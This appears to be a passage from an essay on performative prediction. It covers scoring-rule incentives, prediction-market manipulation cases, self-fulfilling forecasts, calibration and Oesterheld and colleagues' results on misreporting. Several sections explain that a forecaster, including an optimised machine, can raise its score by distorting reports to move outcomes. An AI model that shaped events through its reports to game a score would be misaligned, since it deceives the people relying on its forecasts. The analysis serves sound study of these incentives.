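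A bonus for the outcome the firm wants is one way to align the employee, and we already know that it won't affect her honesty. Her preference for failure is strongest after a report of 0, when failure is worth 2 points more to her than success. If the firm adds 2 points for a release on time, success is worth 4p points more than failure after a report of p, so she never prefers failure. Sabotage earns her at most 1 point, while an honest forecast without interference has an expected total of 0.58 + 1.40 = 1.98 points. In the diagram, the bonus tilts the bowl so that it no longer slopes downwards anywhere on the way to success.

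Such bonuses are expensive if many people could do the damage, since each of them needs a reason not to. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters must cost roughly n times as much as one that isn't designed to prevent the damage.

Markets make interference more tempting, because a trader gains by improving on someone else's forecast. Boutilier describes a "market scoring rule", in which each trader replaces the current forecast with her own, pays the score of the forecast she replaced and receives the score of hers. Suppose the current forecast of a disaster is 1%. Under the quadratic score, a trader who lowers it to 0% and prevents the disaster gains 0.0002 points, while one who raises it to 100% and causes the disaster gains 1.96. A lone forecaster who gave the disaster a 1% chance could score 1 by causing or preventing it and forecasting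 accordingly, but that is only 0.02 more than she expected from doing nothing.

At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, recited the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words speakers would use during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that his list came from these bets, and DL News quoted him telling listeners that he had been tracking the prediction market. To change the outcome, he needed to know about the bets but didn't need to have placed one.

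In April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris jumped to about 22°C on two evenings. Polymarket was using its readings to settle bets on the city's highest daily temperature. One user won $14,000 on the first spike and another won $20,000 on the second (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026, *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*). On the second evening, the reading rose by 5°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply (The Straits Times, *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*). The French weather service complained to the police of tampering, though nobody had confirmed the cause when these reports appeared. If someone did tamper with the sensor, they could change the outcome of the bets without changing the weather, because the bets depended only on the recorded temperature.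 The Straits Times also mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes.

George Santos, a former member of the US Congress, traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union* summarises the findings of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator. Santos bought "yes" contracts, asked his followers online what suit he should wear, and sold at a profit when the price rose. He then bought "no" contracts and sold those at a profit after posting that he hadn't planned to watch the speech on an airport television. He settled the case in July, giving up about $17,500 in profits and paying a penalty of the same size. Although he could decide the outcome, he made his profits by changing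 what other traders expected.

In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged an American soldier with winning about $400,000 on Polymarket by using military secrets, rather than by interfering with the outcome. *U.S. looks into regulating prediction market sites like Kalshi and Polymarket* (Rascoe and Allyn, 2026) describes these as the first US criminal charges over a prediction market bet, and also reports that political candidates have bet on their own campaigns. A candidate may know things about her campaign that nobody else does, but she can also lose on purpose. Her winnings would be the same in either case, so they can't show whether she predicted the result or caused it.

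Some exchanges forbid people to trade on events they can influence, whether or not they use that influence. This makes McCarthy's assumption that forecasters can't influence the event a condition of trading. But the ban can't stop someone from changing the outcome without placing a bet. For example, if people are betting on which words a chief executive will say, the executive can change the outcome by reading out a list of those words.

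## Can a public forecast be correct if it changes what it predicts?

An exchange can forbid people to bet on events they influence, but a forecaster can't obey such a ban if the forecast itself influences the event. Price forecasts can change what farmers plant, and polls can change how people vote. Several twentieth-century scholars concluded that a correct public forecast of a social event was impossible, or at least that nobody could count on making one.

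### The regress and the bank run

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the argument to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing one can falsify it. Suppose an economist forecasts a high price for wheat. Farmers respond by planting more, and the price falls. If she allows for this and publishes a lower forecast, they plant less and the price rises above it. However many times she corrects the forecast, the farmers' response seems to make it wrong again.

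The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led Oedipus's parents to abandon him, which helped cause his father's death. One of Popper's examples was a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believed it would sell on the third day, and prices would fall earlier than forecast.

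Forecasts can also make themselves true. The sociologist Robert Merton, who had written about "suicidal" prophecies in 1936, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a fictional bank run. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes the steps. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money. A second notices, comes to believe the same and withdraws his. Each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more likely to believe it, until the bank fails.

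Merton required the original belief to be false. Biggs prefers "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if people could have held a different one that would have created a different reality. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. In a bank run, for example, the depositors think the failure proves that they were right about the bank, when their own withdrawals caused it.

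The bank run shows that a forecast can change an event and still be correct. The economist can't be correct in this way, because her readers push the price away from whatever she publishes.

### Why the curve must cross the diagonal

Two papers answered Morgenstern's argument in 1954. One, by Herbert Simon, was about election forecasts. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a published forecast says she will win, some of her supporters think she is safe and stay at home, so she loses half a percentage point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. (She gains votes at the same rate if the forecast is below 50%.) A forecast of 60% would then give her 55%, and a forecast of 55% would give her 57.5%. But a forecast of 56⅔% would be correct, because she would then get 56⅔%.

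Simon showed that such a number exists even when we don't know the formula. Let p be the published vote share and f(p) the share she then receives. (Vote shares aren't probabilities, but they also lie between 0 and 1.) If we plot f on a square, the diagonal marks the points where the result equals the forecast. The curve can't be below the diagonal at p = 0, because her share can't be negative, or above it at p = 1, because her share can't exceed 1. So if the curve has no jumps, it must touch or cross the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p.

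This is the intermediate value theorem applied to the gap f(p) − p, which starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Simon used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any set that is closed (includes its boundary), bounded (doesn't extend to infinity) and convex (contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). Any continuous function that maps such a set into itself leaves at least one point where it was. This can fail for a set that isn't convex, such as a ring, where a slight rotation moves every point.

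When a forecast is a single number, the set is the line from 0 to 1 and the simpler theorem is enough. Brouwer's theorem is needed when a forecast contains several numbers that affect one another. For example, the possible vote shares of three candidates form a triangle. If the result changes continuously with the published forecast, each forecast in the triangle leads to a result in the triangle, so at least one forecast must exactly match the result it produces.

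The other paper was Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Their example was a commodity market in which the announced price, P, affects what suppliers expect, and therefore how much they produce and the price that results, p. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) summarises this as p = R(P). Grunberg and Modigliani proved that if R is continuous and bounded, at least one announced price would be correct.

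Suppose if farmers expect a price of E pounds a tonne, they plant a crop that sells for 300 − E/2 pounds. With no forecast, they expect last year's price of £240, and the crop sells for £180. An economist who keeps her forecast to herself should therefore predict £180. If she publishes that number and the farmers believe it, they will plant less and the crop will sell for £210. The correct public forecast is £200, because if farmers believe it, the crop will sell for £200. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in finding the private prediction in the first place.

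Their theorem holds even if the economist's corrections don't get smaller. The philosopher Roger Buck assumed otherwise in 1963, when he read the theorem as a claim that a forecaster could reach a correct forecast through a series of failed ones. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake in a short reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). Suppose that the candidate loses two points, instead of half a point, for each point of forecast above 50%. A forecaster who starts at 60% and keeps publishing the previous result will go to 40%, 80%, 0% and 100%, then alternate between 0% and 100% for ever. A forecast of 53⅓% would still have been correct if she had published it at the start.

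The regress therefore shows that one method of finding a correct forecast may fail, but it doesn't show that no correct forecast exists. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg maintained that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists. He also discussed an argument by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum that self-defeating predictions occur in the natural sciences, for example when a gun's fire-control system corrects its aim in response to a predicted miss.

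### Can mathematics prove a fact about voters?

In 1982, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's proof, partly because it treated votes as continuous, although the number of voters is always whole. The physicist John Barrow repeated this objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, *In short* (1998), after the economist Steven Durlauf had criticised him for missing the point. Barrow argued that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete things like choices.

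He and Aubert are right that a whole number of votes can't vary continuously, but the proof's conclusion still nearly holds if voters react gradually. Suppose a million people vote, and changing the published forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than nine. As we raise the forecast from zero votes to a million, the result starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If no forecast is exactly right, the result must go from above the forecast to below it between two neighbouring forecasts. The gap between forecast and result can change by at most ten votes in that step, so one of the two forecasts must be within five votes of the result it produces.

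The objection matters even less when the forecast is a probability, because a voter's chance of voting can vary smoothly even though she either votes or doesn't. If publishing a forecast of p makes her chance of voting 1 − p, then a forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. A large, sudden reaction is a more serious problem. If a fifth of the electorate stays at home as soon as the forecast passes 55%, the result may jump past the point where it would equal the forecast, and adding more voters won't help.

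Aubert also denied that mathematics alone can establish facts about the world, even facts about what is possible. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) similarly argues that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. Simon replied to his critics in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

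The theorem can't show that voters react gradually, which someone would have to find out by studying voters. But Morgenstern's regress was also argued without studying voters, and one consistent model in which a public forecast comes true is enough to refute the claim that this can't happen. Aubert added that the proof was redundant, because we already know from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true. But a forecast may have come true because few people read it or cared about it, so this experience is weak evidence about forecasts that provoke a strong reaction.

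### What the forecaster must know

A proof that a correct forecast exists doesn't show the forecaster how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's economist has to know every equation in the model, including how much suppliers will believe her. In the wheat example, £200 is correct only if farmers believe the forecast completely. If their expectations settle halfway between the forecast and last year's £240, the correct forecast is £192. If the economist overrates her influence and announces £200 instead, the crop will sell for £190.

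Mistakes can also persist from one harvest to the next. Palacio-Vera describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model, in which each year's crop depends on what farmers expected when they planted. If public forecasts are perfect and certain stability conditions hold, the price settles down after some oscillation. If the forecasts are imperfect, the price never reaches its equilibrium.

In Palacio-Vera's own model, people act on what they expect most others to do, and they revise those expectations after their own forecasting errors. "Trackers" do what they expect most people to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. A depositor who joins a run is a tracker, and a driver who avoids the road she expects others to take is a hermit. When there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe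 her.

With trackers, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one isn't. Each depositor acts on guesses about the others, and an outsider may be unable to predict those guesses. If everyone believes a public forecast, they all act on it instead. The forecaster's main problem is then getting people to believe her.

### Reactions with no correct forecast

If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, even a fully informed forecaster may have no correct forecast to give. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large COVID-19 outbreak is above one half. In their simplified version, the measures always prevent the outbreak, and without them it always happens. The probability of an outbreak given the forecast, f(p), is therefore 1 for every forecast up to 0.5 and 0 for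 every forecast above it. The curve never meets the diagonal, where the forecast would equal the resulting probability.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by making her forecasts conditional on the government's measures. If she gives an outbreak probability 1 without the measures and probability 0 with them, both statements stay true whatever the government does. But she no longer gives a single probability that an outbreak will happen.

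A less predictable government would also help. Suppose it acts when the forecast exceeds a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. The chance of an outbreak then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises through that range, and a forecast of 0.5 is correct. The forecaster needs to be very precise, because raising the forecast by one percentage point lowers the chance of an outbreak by ten points.

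Markets can produce jumps in a less obvious way. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

A simpler market than Jordan's shows how using more data can cause this. An official knows whether the coming harvest will be good or bad, but grain merchants don't. They therefore sell the same amount from their stores either way, and grain costs £90 after a good harvest and £110 after a bad one. If they knew, they would sell more before a good harvest and less before a bad one, and the price after the harvest would be £100 in both cases. If the official forecasts £90 in good years and £110 in bad ones, the merchants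 can infer the harvest from her forecast, so the price is £100 and she is wrong. If she forecasts £100 every year, they learn nothing, so the price is £90 or £110 and she is wrong again.

Even a penny's difference between her two forecasts would reveal the harvest and make the reaction jump. She could forecast correctly by ignoring what she knows and announcing every year that £90 and £110 are equally likely.

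### One bank with three correct forecasts

Other reactions allow several correct forecasts. If f falls as the forecast rises, as in the candidate's election, the gap f(p) − p also falls, so it can be zero only once. In a bank run, f rises with the forecast, because depositors who read that the bank may fail are more likely to withdraw their money. Suppose that the probability of failure after a published forecast of p is

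f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of those forecasts is correct. Others are wrong by small amounts:

| Published probability of failure | Actual probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

If a forecaster publishes 0.5 and then keeps updating her forecast to match the latest actual probability, her forecasts will move to 0.48, then 0.45, and eventually approach 0.1. If she starts at 0.7, they will approach 0.9. She will never reach 0.6 this way unless she starts there, because the reaction magnifies small errors near 0.6.

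If a client asks only for a correct forecast, the forecaster can still choose whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. Asking her to be sincere doesn't narrow the choice. If she knows how depositors react, she will believe the probability of failure is 0.1 once she has published 0.1, and 0.9 once she has published 0.9. Either report would therefore be sincere, even though it helps to bring about the outcome it predicts.

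The farmer who wanted rain could not use an honest forecast to bring it about. But a forecaster who owns shares in the bank can publish 0.1, one who has bet on its collapse can publish 0.9, and nobody can accuse either of a false report. A forecaster with no such interest needs another basis for choosing a number, such as the scoring rule or a convention agreed in advance.

### Calibration when no forecast is correct

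A forecaster who faces a jump can't give a correct probability on any particular day, but she can still have a good record. The weakest test of a record is whether her average forecast matches the overall frequency. In the COVID-19 example, someone who alternated between giving an outbreak a probability of 100% and 0% would be wrong every time and still pass. Calibration is a stricter test, because the forecast must match the frequency separately for each probability she gives.

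Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, even one picked by an adversary who knows her method, as long as she chooses her forecasts partly at random. She needs to know only her own record, not anything about the weather. Suppose it has rained on three more of the days when she said 0.50 than that forecast implied, and on one fewer of the days when she said 0.51. She then picks 0.51 three times as often as 0.50. If it rains, she is three times as likely to reduce the smaller error as to increase the larger one, so the two effects roughly cancel. The same is true in reverse if it stays dry, so on average neither outcome makes her calibration much worse. Foster and Sergiu Hart later named this technique "forecast hedging".

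In Foster and Vohra's result, the adversary has to choose the outcome before seeing which number the forecaster has drawn, but a government that responds to the published forecast does see the number. Perdomo therefore uses a later procedure called K29, by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, which works even if the outcome depends on the exact number published. Before each forecast, the forecaster adds up her past errors (outcome minus forecast) for every possible report p, giving more weight to forecasts that were close to p. A positive total means that outbreaks were more common than she forecast when her forecasts were near p. She reports 1 if the total at 1 is zero or positive, and 0 if the total at 0 is zero or negative. Otherwise, she reports a p at which the total is zero.

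If the weight is 1 minus the distance between the old forecast and p, her first seven weeks with the COVID-19 threshold look like this:

| Week | Forecast | Measures | Outbreak | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Yes | No | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | No | Yes | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | No | Yes | +0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Yes | No | −0.70 |
| 5 | 0.47 | No | Yes | +0.53 |
| 6 | 0.62 | Yes | No | −0.62 |
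| 7 | 0.47 | No | Yes | +0.53 |

Over time, her forecasts cluster just above and just below 0.5. Anyone who groups similar forecasts will find that she said about 50% and that an outbreak happened about half the time. Someone who looks at the exact figures can predict outbreaks much better, because an outbreak follows every forecast of 0.5 or less and no forecast above 0.5.

The intermediate value theorem applies here too. Simon needed the public to react without jumps, but K29 needs this only of the weights, which ensures that the total passes through zero as it goes from positive to negative. The forecaster controls the weights herself, so she doesn't have to assume anything about the public or know its reaction function.

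Perdomo turns this into a method for finding a single forecasting rule. The forecaster runs the procedure for n rounds, keeps the rule from each round, and then picks one of them at random whenever she needs a forecast. He proves that the error on the calibration tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so running a hundred times as many rounds makes it about ten times smaller. This holds for any reaction to the forecast, even one that changes abruptly as the forecast changes, provided that the tests treat nearby forecasts similarly.

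He also shows that a calibrated forecaster can have a very poor quadratic score. In his example, the probability of the event is always 0.01 higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.01 lower for forecasts above 0.5, so no forecast is correct. The forecaster can be as well calibrated as anyone could ask by mixing 0.5 with a forecast just above it, but her average score will be about 0.50, close to the worst available from any report. If she reported 0 every time, she would still be off by 0.01, but her average score would be 0.98.

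## What does a score-maximizer report when the report moves the outcome?

In that last example, a forecaster who wanted to maximize her score would sacrifice calibration and always report 0, even though she wouldn't believe it and the quadratic score is strictly proper. An error of 0.01 hardly matters, but the same incentive can produce much larger errors.

### Stable reports and optimal reports

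When a report can move the outcome, "the best report" can mean two things. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) names both. In one of its examples, a bank estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default and charges more interest if the risk looks high. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the bank's statistical model helps produce the data the bank later uses to judge the model.

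Banks and other users of such models usually respond by retraining. They fit the model to the latest data, use it, collect new data and fit it again. The model stops changing once it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average error when each model is measured on the data that its own use produces.

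For a single probability, with S(p, q) again the expected score for a report p when the true probability is q, the definitions are:

- p is performatively stable if S(p, f(p)) ≥ S(r, f(p)) for every other report r;
- p is performatively optimal if S(p, f(p)) ≥ S(r, f(r)) for every other report r.

The first definition compares p with other reports using the probability that results from reporting p, while the second evaluates each report using the probability that results from that report. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report against a fixed probability is that probability, so a report is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

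Suppose that a newspaper publishes the probability that a city's petrol stations will run dry this week. Some drivers fill their tanks early when they read it, so every ten percentage points in the forecast add three to the true probability:

f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6).

(The numbers are a case of a biased coin that Perdomo and colleagues use to separate their two definitions.) The only correct report is 0.6. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and keeps publishing the latest true probability will go to 0.57, 0.591 and 0.597, and so approach 0.6. But 0.6 is not the report that pays best:

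| Report | True probability after it | Score for an honest report of that probability | Lost by misreporting | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5700 | 0.5098 | 0.0098 | 0.5000 |
| 0.6 | 0.6000 | 0.5200 | 0 | 0.5200 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.5300 | 0.0055 | 0.5245 |
| 0.8 | 0.6600 | 0.5512 | 0.0392 | 0.5120 |
| 1 | 0.7200 | 0.5968 | 0.1568 | 0.4400 |

Reporting 0.675 makes a shortage a little more likely and therefore easier to predict, which raises her expected score by 0.0100. The inaccuracy of her report lowers it by 0.0055, leaving a net gain of 0.0045. If she exaggerates further, the penalty grows faster than the gain.

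### The accuracy term and the influence term

The slope of her expected score shows the two motives separately. Oesterheld and colleagues derive it from the convex curve G. If g is the slope of G, then raising the report slightly from p changes the expected score at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

With more than two outcomes, g is a list of slopes and the derivatives are matrices, so the expression becomes Dg(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p). For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the expression is 4(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(4p − 2).

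The first part is the accuracy term, which pulls the report towards the true probability and vanishes when they match. The second part is the influence term, and it alone reflects what she gains by changing the event's chances through her report. In the quadratic case, 4p − 2 is how much more she will score if the event happens than if it doesn't, given her report, and f′(p) is how strongly her report affects the event's chances.

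At a report of 0.6 she holds sixty of the hundred tickets on the menu. Counting her starting balance, she will be 0.40 points better off if the petrol runs out than if it doesn't. The sixty-first ticket costs 0.0242 points and is worth 0.0241 to her, so on its own it is a slightly bad bet. But buying it means reporting 0.61, which raises the probability of a shortage by 0.003 and makes her existing position worth 0.0012 more. She keeps buying overpriced tickets until her report reaches 0.675, where the accuracy term (−0.21) and the influence term (+0.21) cancel.

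A forecaster who ignored the influence term would adjust her report until it matched the true probability, and stop at 0.6. She could be paid by the same rule as a forecaster who included the term, and know just as much about drivers, but she would treat the probability as given rather than as something her report helps to set. Some ways of training a machine also leave the term out.

The influence term can also lead her to understate the risk. Suppose the city sends more tankers when the forecast is higher, making a shortage less likely, and that f(p) = 0.6 − 0.3(p − 0.6). The correct report is still 0.6, but the report that maximizes her expected score is about 0.58. The lower report brings fewer tankers, which raises the true probability to about 0.61 and makes the event slightly more predictable.

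### Why she forecasts a certain bank run

In the bank-run example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 were all correct forecasts of failure. Here they are with two incorrect ones:

| Published probability of failure | Actual probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting that the bank will certainly fail, although the probability of failure is then 94.6%. If she had to choose a forecast that matched the probability it produced, she would be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9 and would avoid 0.6. Without that restriction, she can score higher by reporting either about 0.03 or 1. She chooses 1 because depositors' reactions make the outcome more certain at that end. A forecast of 1 leaves a 5.4% chance of survival, while a forecast of 0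 leaves an 8.1% chance of failure.

At a report of 1, the accuracy term is −0.22 and the influence term is +0.53, so she would report a higher number if probabilities could exceed 1. Under the logarithmic score, which has an infinite penalty for false certainty, she would publish about 97%, and the bank would fail with a probability of about 94%.

### How common the problem is, and how large

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that makes that probability the only correct forecast but gives some other report a higher expected score. They also show that if one draws a smooth reaction function at random, from any distribution that doesn't favour particular values or slopes, the probability is zero that a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has the highest expected score.

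The two terms explain why. At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero, so the first small step away from honesty costs almost nothing. The influence term is normally not zero, so a step in the right direction brings a gain. Honesty can be optimal there only by coincidence, either because the reaction is flat at exactly that point or because the forecaster has nothing riding on the event, as with a report of 0.5 under the quadratic score. (A report of 0 or 1 is different. If announcing that an event is certain really makes it certain, she can do no better.)

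"Almost never" says nothing about how far off she will be. For two outcomes, setting the two terms equal gives the error of any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

Under the quadratic score, the error equals the slope of the reaction times the report's distance from one half. In the petrol example it is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525. The error can therefore never exceed half the steepest slope of f. If a ten-point change in the forecast changes the event's probability by at most one point, her report will be off by at most five points. Under the logarithmic score, the limit in this case is about 2.2 points. Oesterheld and colleagues found by simulation that, for straight-line reactions with slopes of up to 0.5, some position of the fixed point produces an error equal to the limit under either score.

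As the report affects the outcome less, the forecaster's gain from misreporting shrinks even faster than the error. In the petrol example, misreporting by 7.5 percentage points gains her an extra 0.0045 points. If drivers reacted half as strongly, the gain would fall to about 0.0006. A human forecaster might well not misreport for so little, since she would have to work out how drivers react and would risk being caught. A machine tuned very precisely by an optimisation procedure might misreport even for a gain that small.

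When the outcome reacts strongly to the report, a report can be far from the fixed point and still be nearly accurate. Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.97(p − 0.6). The only correct report is still 0.6, which scores 0.52. A report of 1 makes the event 98.8% likely and scores 0.976. That report is 40 percentage points from the fixed point but only 1.2 points from the resulting probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, as the slope approaches 1, no strictly proper rule can guarantee that the best report stays anywhere near the fixed point.

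The correct report can even have the lowest score. Let f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5), so that 0.5 is the only correct report. It scores 0.50, and every other report scores more, up to 0.80 for a report of 0 or 1. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves more generally that the only stable machine-learning model can have the highest average error, by an arbitrarily large margin. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data depend only weakly on the model. When the dependence is strong, a model that settles after retraining isn't necessarily a good one.

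A best report can also exist when no report is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats an example of this and notes that outcomes often jump when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold. In the COVID-19 example, where no forecast is correct, the highest-scoring report is exactly 0.5, which scores 0.50 whatever happens. The forecaster reports a 50% chance of an outbreak, knowing that the government will respond by doing nothing and an outbreak is certain.

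### Rules that nearly restore honesty

Given the error formula, a principal can reduce the error by choosing a rule that makes g(p)/g′(p) small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues do this with an exponential curve, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. Its slope g(p) is e^(Kp), and g′(p) is K times that, so the ratio is 1/K at every report. If the slope of the reaction never exceeds 0.3, K = 30 keeps the error within one percentage point. In the petrol example, the forecaster would report 0.614 and the true probability would be 0.604. For two outcomes, a principal who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error as small as he likes.

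The stakes, however, become absurdly uneven. With K = 30, a small misreport loses about 150 times as much score near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Between 0.25 and 0.75 the ratio is about 3.3 million, so if the score were paid in money, an error that costs a penny near 0.25 would cost about £33,000 near 0.75. A person would ignore the forecasts with trivial stakes, and a machine trained on such a score might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small error has stakes that vary exponentially, and that the variation grows as one demands more accuracy or allows for reports with more influence on the outcome.

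The exponential rule also favours one outcome. Under it, the bank forecaster would publish about a 94% chance of failure, and the bank would then fail with a probability of 92%. Under the rule's mirror image, she would publish about 8%, and the bank would probably survive. Both forecasts are nearly honest. Whoever picks the rule therefore in effect decides whether the bank is likely to fail, perhaps without meaning to.

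With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. They also prove that, for weak reactions, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the strength of the reaction.

In a three-candidate election, a forecaster can sometimes raise her expected score by misreporting two candidates' chances to change the third's. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 60% plus a quarter of B's published lead over C, because some of C's supporters switch to A if B seems to be pulling ahead of C. B and C always share the remaining probability equally. The only forecast that matches the chances it produces is 60% for A and 20% each for B and C, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.44. The highest-scoring forecast is about 66% for A, 29% for B and 5% for C. The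 true chances are then about 66%, 17% and 17%, and the expected score rises to about 0.465. The forecast is still accurate about A, but it invents a lead for B over C because that moves votes to A, and a more likely winner is easier to predict.

The general proof uses the same trick. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and G is a bowl above it, with contour lines joining forecasts where G is equal. The plane that touches the bowl at any report is level in the direction of the contour, so an error in that direction lowers the expected score very little. If the error also shifts the true probabilities toward higher G, the expected score rises overall. With only two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so there is no contour to move along. A rule could penalize errors along the contour heavily at some forecasts, but every bowl has contours, and somewhere on them a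 shift of this kind will make an inaccurate report score better than an accurate one.

### Errors with five outcomes

To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes under the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random reactions, each a straight-line function of the report, and searched for the highest-scoring report in each. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

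The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the error produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The best reports were further from the fixed point, by 0.152 on average. The theoretical limit based on the strength of the reaction was very loose, exceeding the actual error by about 0.40 on average. The fixed point's distance from an even split between the outcomes predicted the error better than the strength of the reaction did, though neither predicted it very well.

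These averages describe forecasters with a great deal of influence over the outcome. The simulation drew new true probabilities at random for each outcome the forecaster might declare certain, so switching her forecast from one outcome to another could change those probabilities almost completely. I read the 0.100 as evidence that the errors are substantial when influence is strong, not as an estimate of the errors for economists or pollsters.

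### Audits

An employer who can't fix the scoring rule might try to catch misreporting. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) makes the forecaster's pay depend partly on an audit. The further her report is from the true probability, the more likely she is to fail the audit and pay a penalty. In Chan's "drift" model, the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as in the petrol example. In the "reversion" model, a confident forecast pushes it back towards 50%, as in Simon's election example.

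Chan proves that no strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal in either model, however large the penalty, unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Like the score, an audit of this kind barely penalizes the first small departure from the truth, so some exaggeration still raises the expected score after the penalty. Heavier penalties reduce the exaggeration. Without an audit, Chan's formula gives 0.675 for the petrol forecaster, as before. If the expected penalty, in points of the quadratic score, is twice the square of her report's distance from 0.6, she reports 0.621. If it is twenty times the square, she reports 0.603.

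Chan proposes replacing the scoring rule with a fixed salary, subject to the audit. With no score to improve, the forecaster has no reason to influence the event, and she minimises the expected penalty by reporting the truth. This requires the auditor to recognise the truth, but Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one. Chan also concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

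I think another problem is that Chan counts a report as honest if it equals the probability before anyone publishes a forecast. That probability is also the fixed point in the drift model, but not in the reversion model. Suppose that, in the reversion model, a candidate would have an 80% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. Publishing 80% cuts her chance to 69%. The forecast that remains correct after publication is about 73%, while the report with the best expected quadratic score is 68%, which gives her a 76% chance. The salary and audit would produce the report of 80%, which is correct only if it isn't published.

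Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem for ordinary scoring rules and suggest another way to reward accuracy alone. They score the forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the probabilities it produces. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same petrol forecast, p, in two similar cities whose drivers don't affect each other. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outcomes in the two cities, with 1 for a shortage and 0 for none, and let the forecaster's penalty be (p − y₁)(p − y₂). The average penalty is (p − f(p))², where f(p) is the probability of a shortage after p is published. This is zero for a correct report and positive for any other, so she gains nothing by making shortages more predictable. But the method needs two independent outcomes of the same forecast, so it can't be used to score a forecast of whether a single bank will fail.

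### A motive without a favourite outcome

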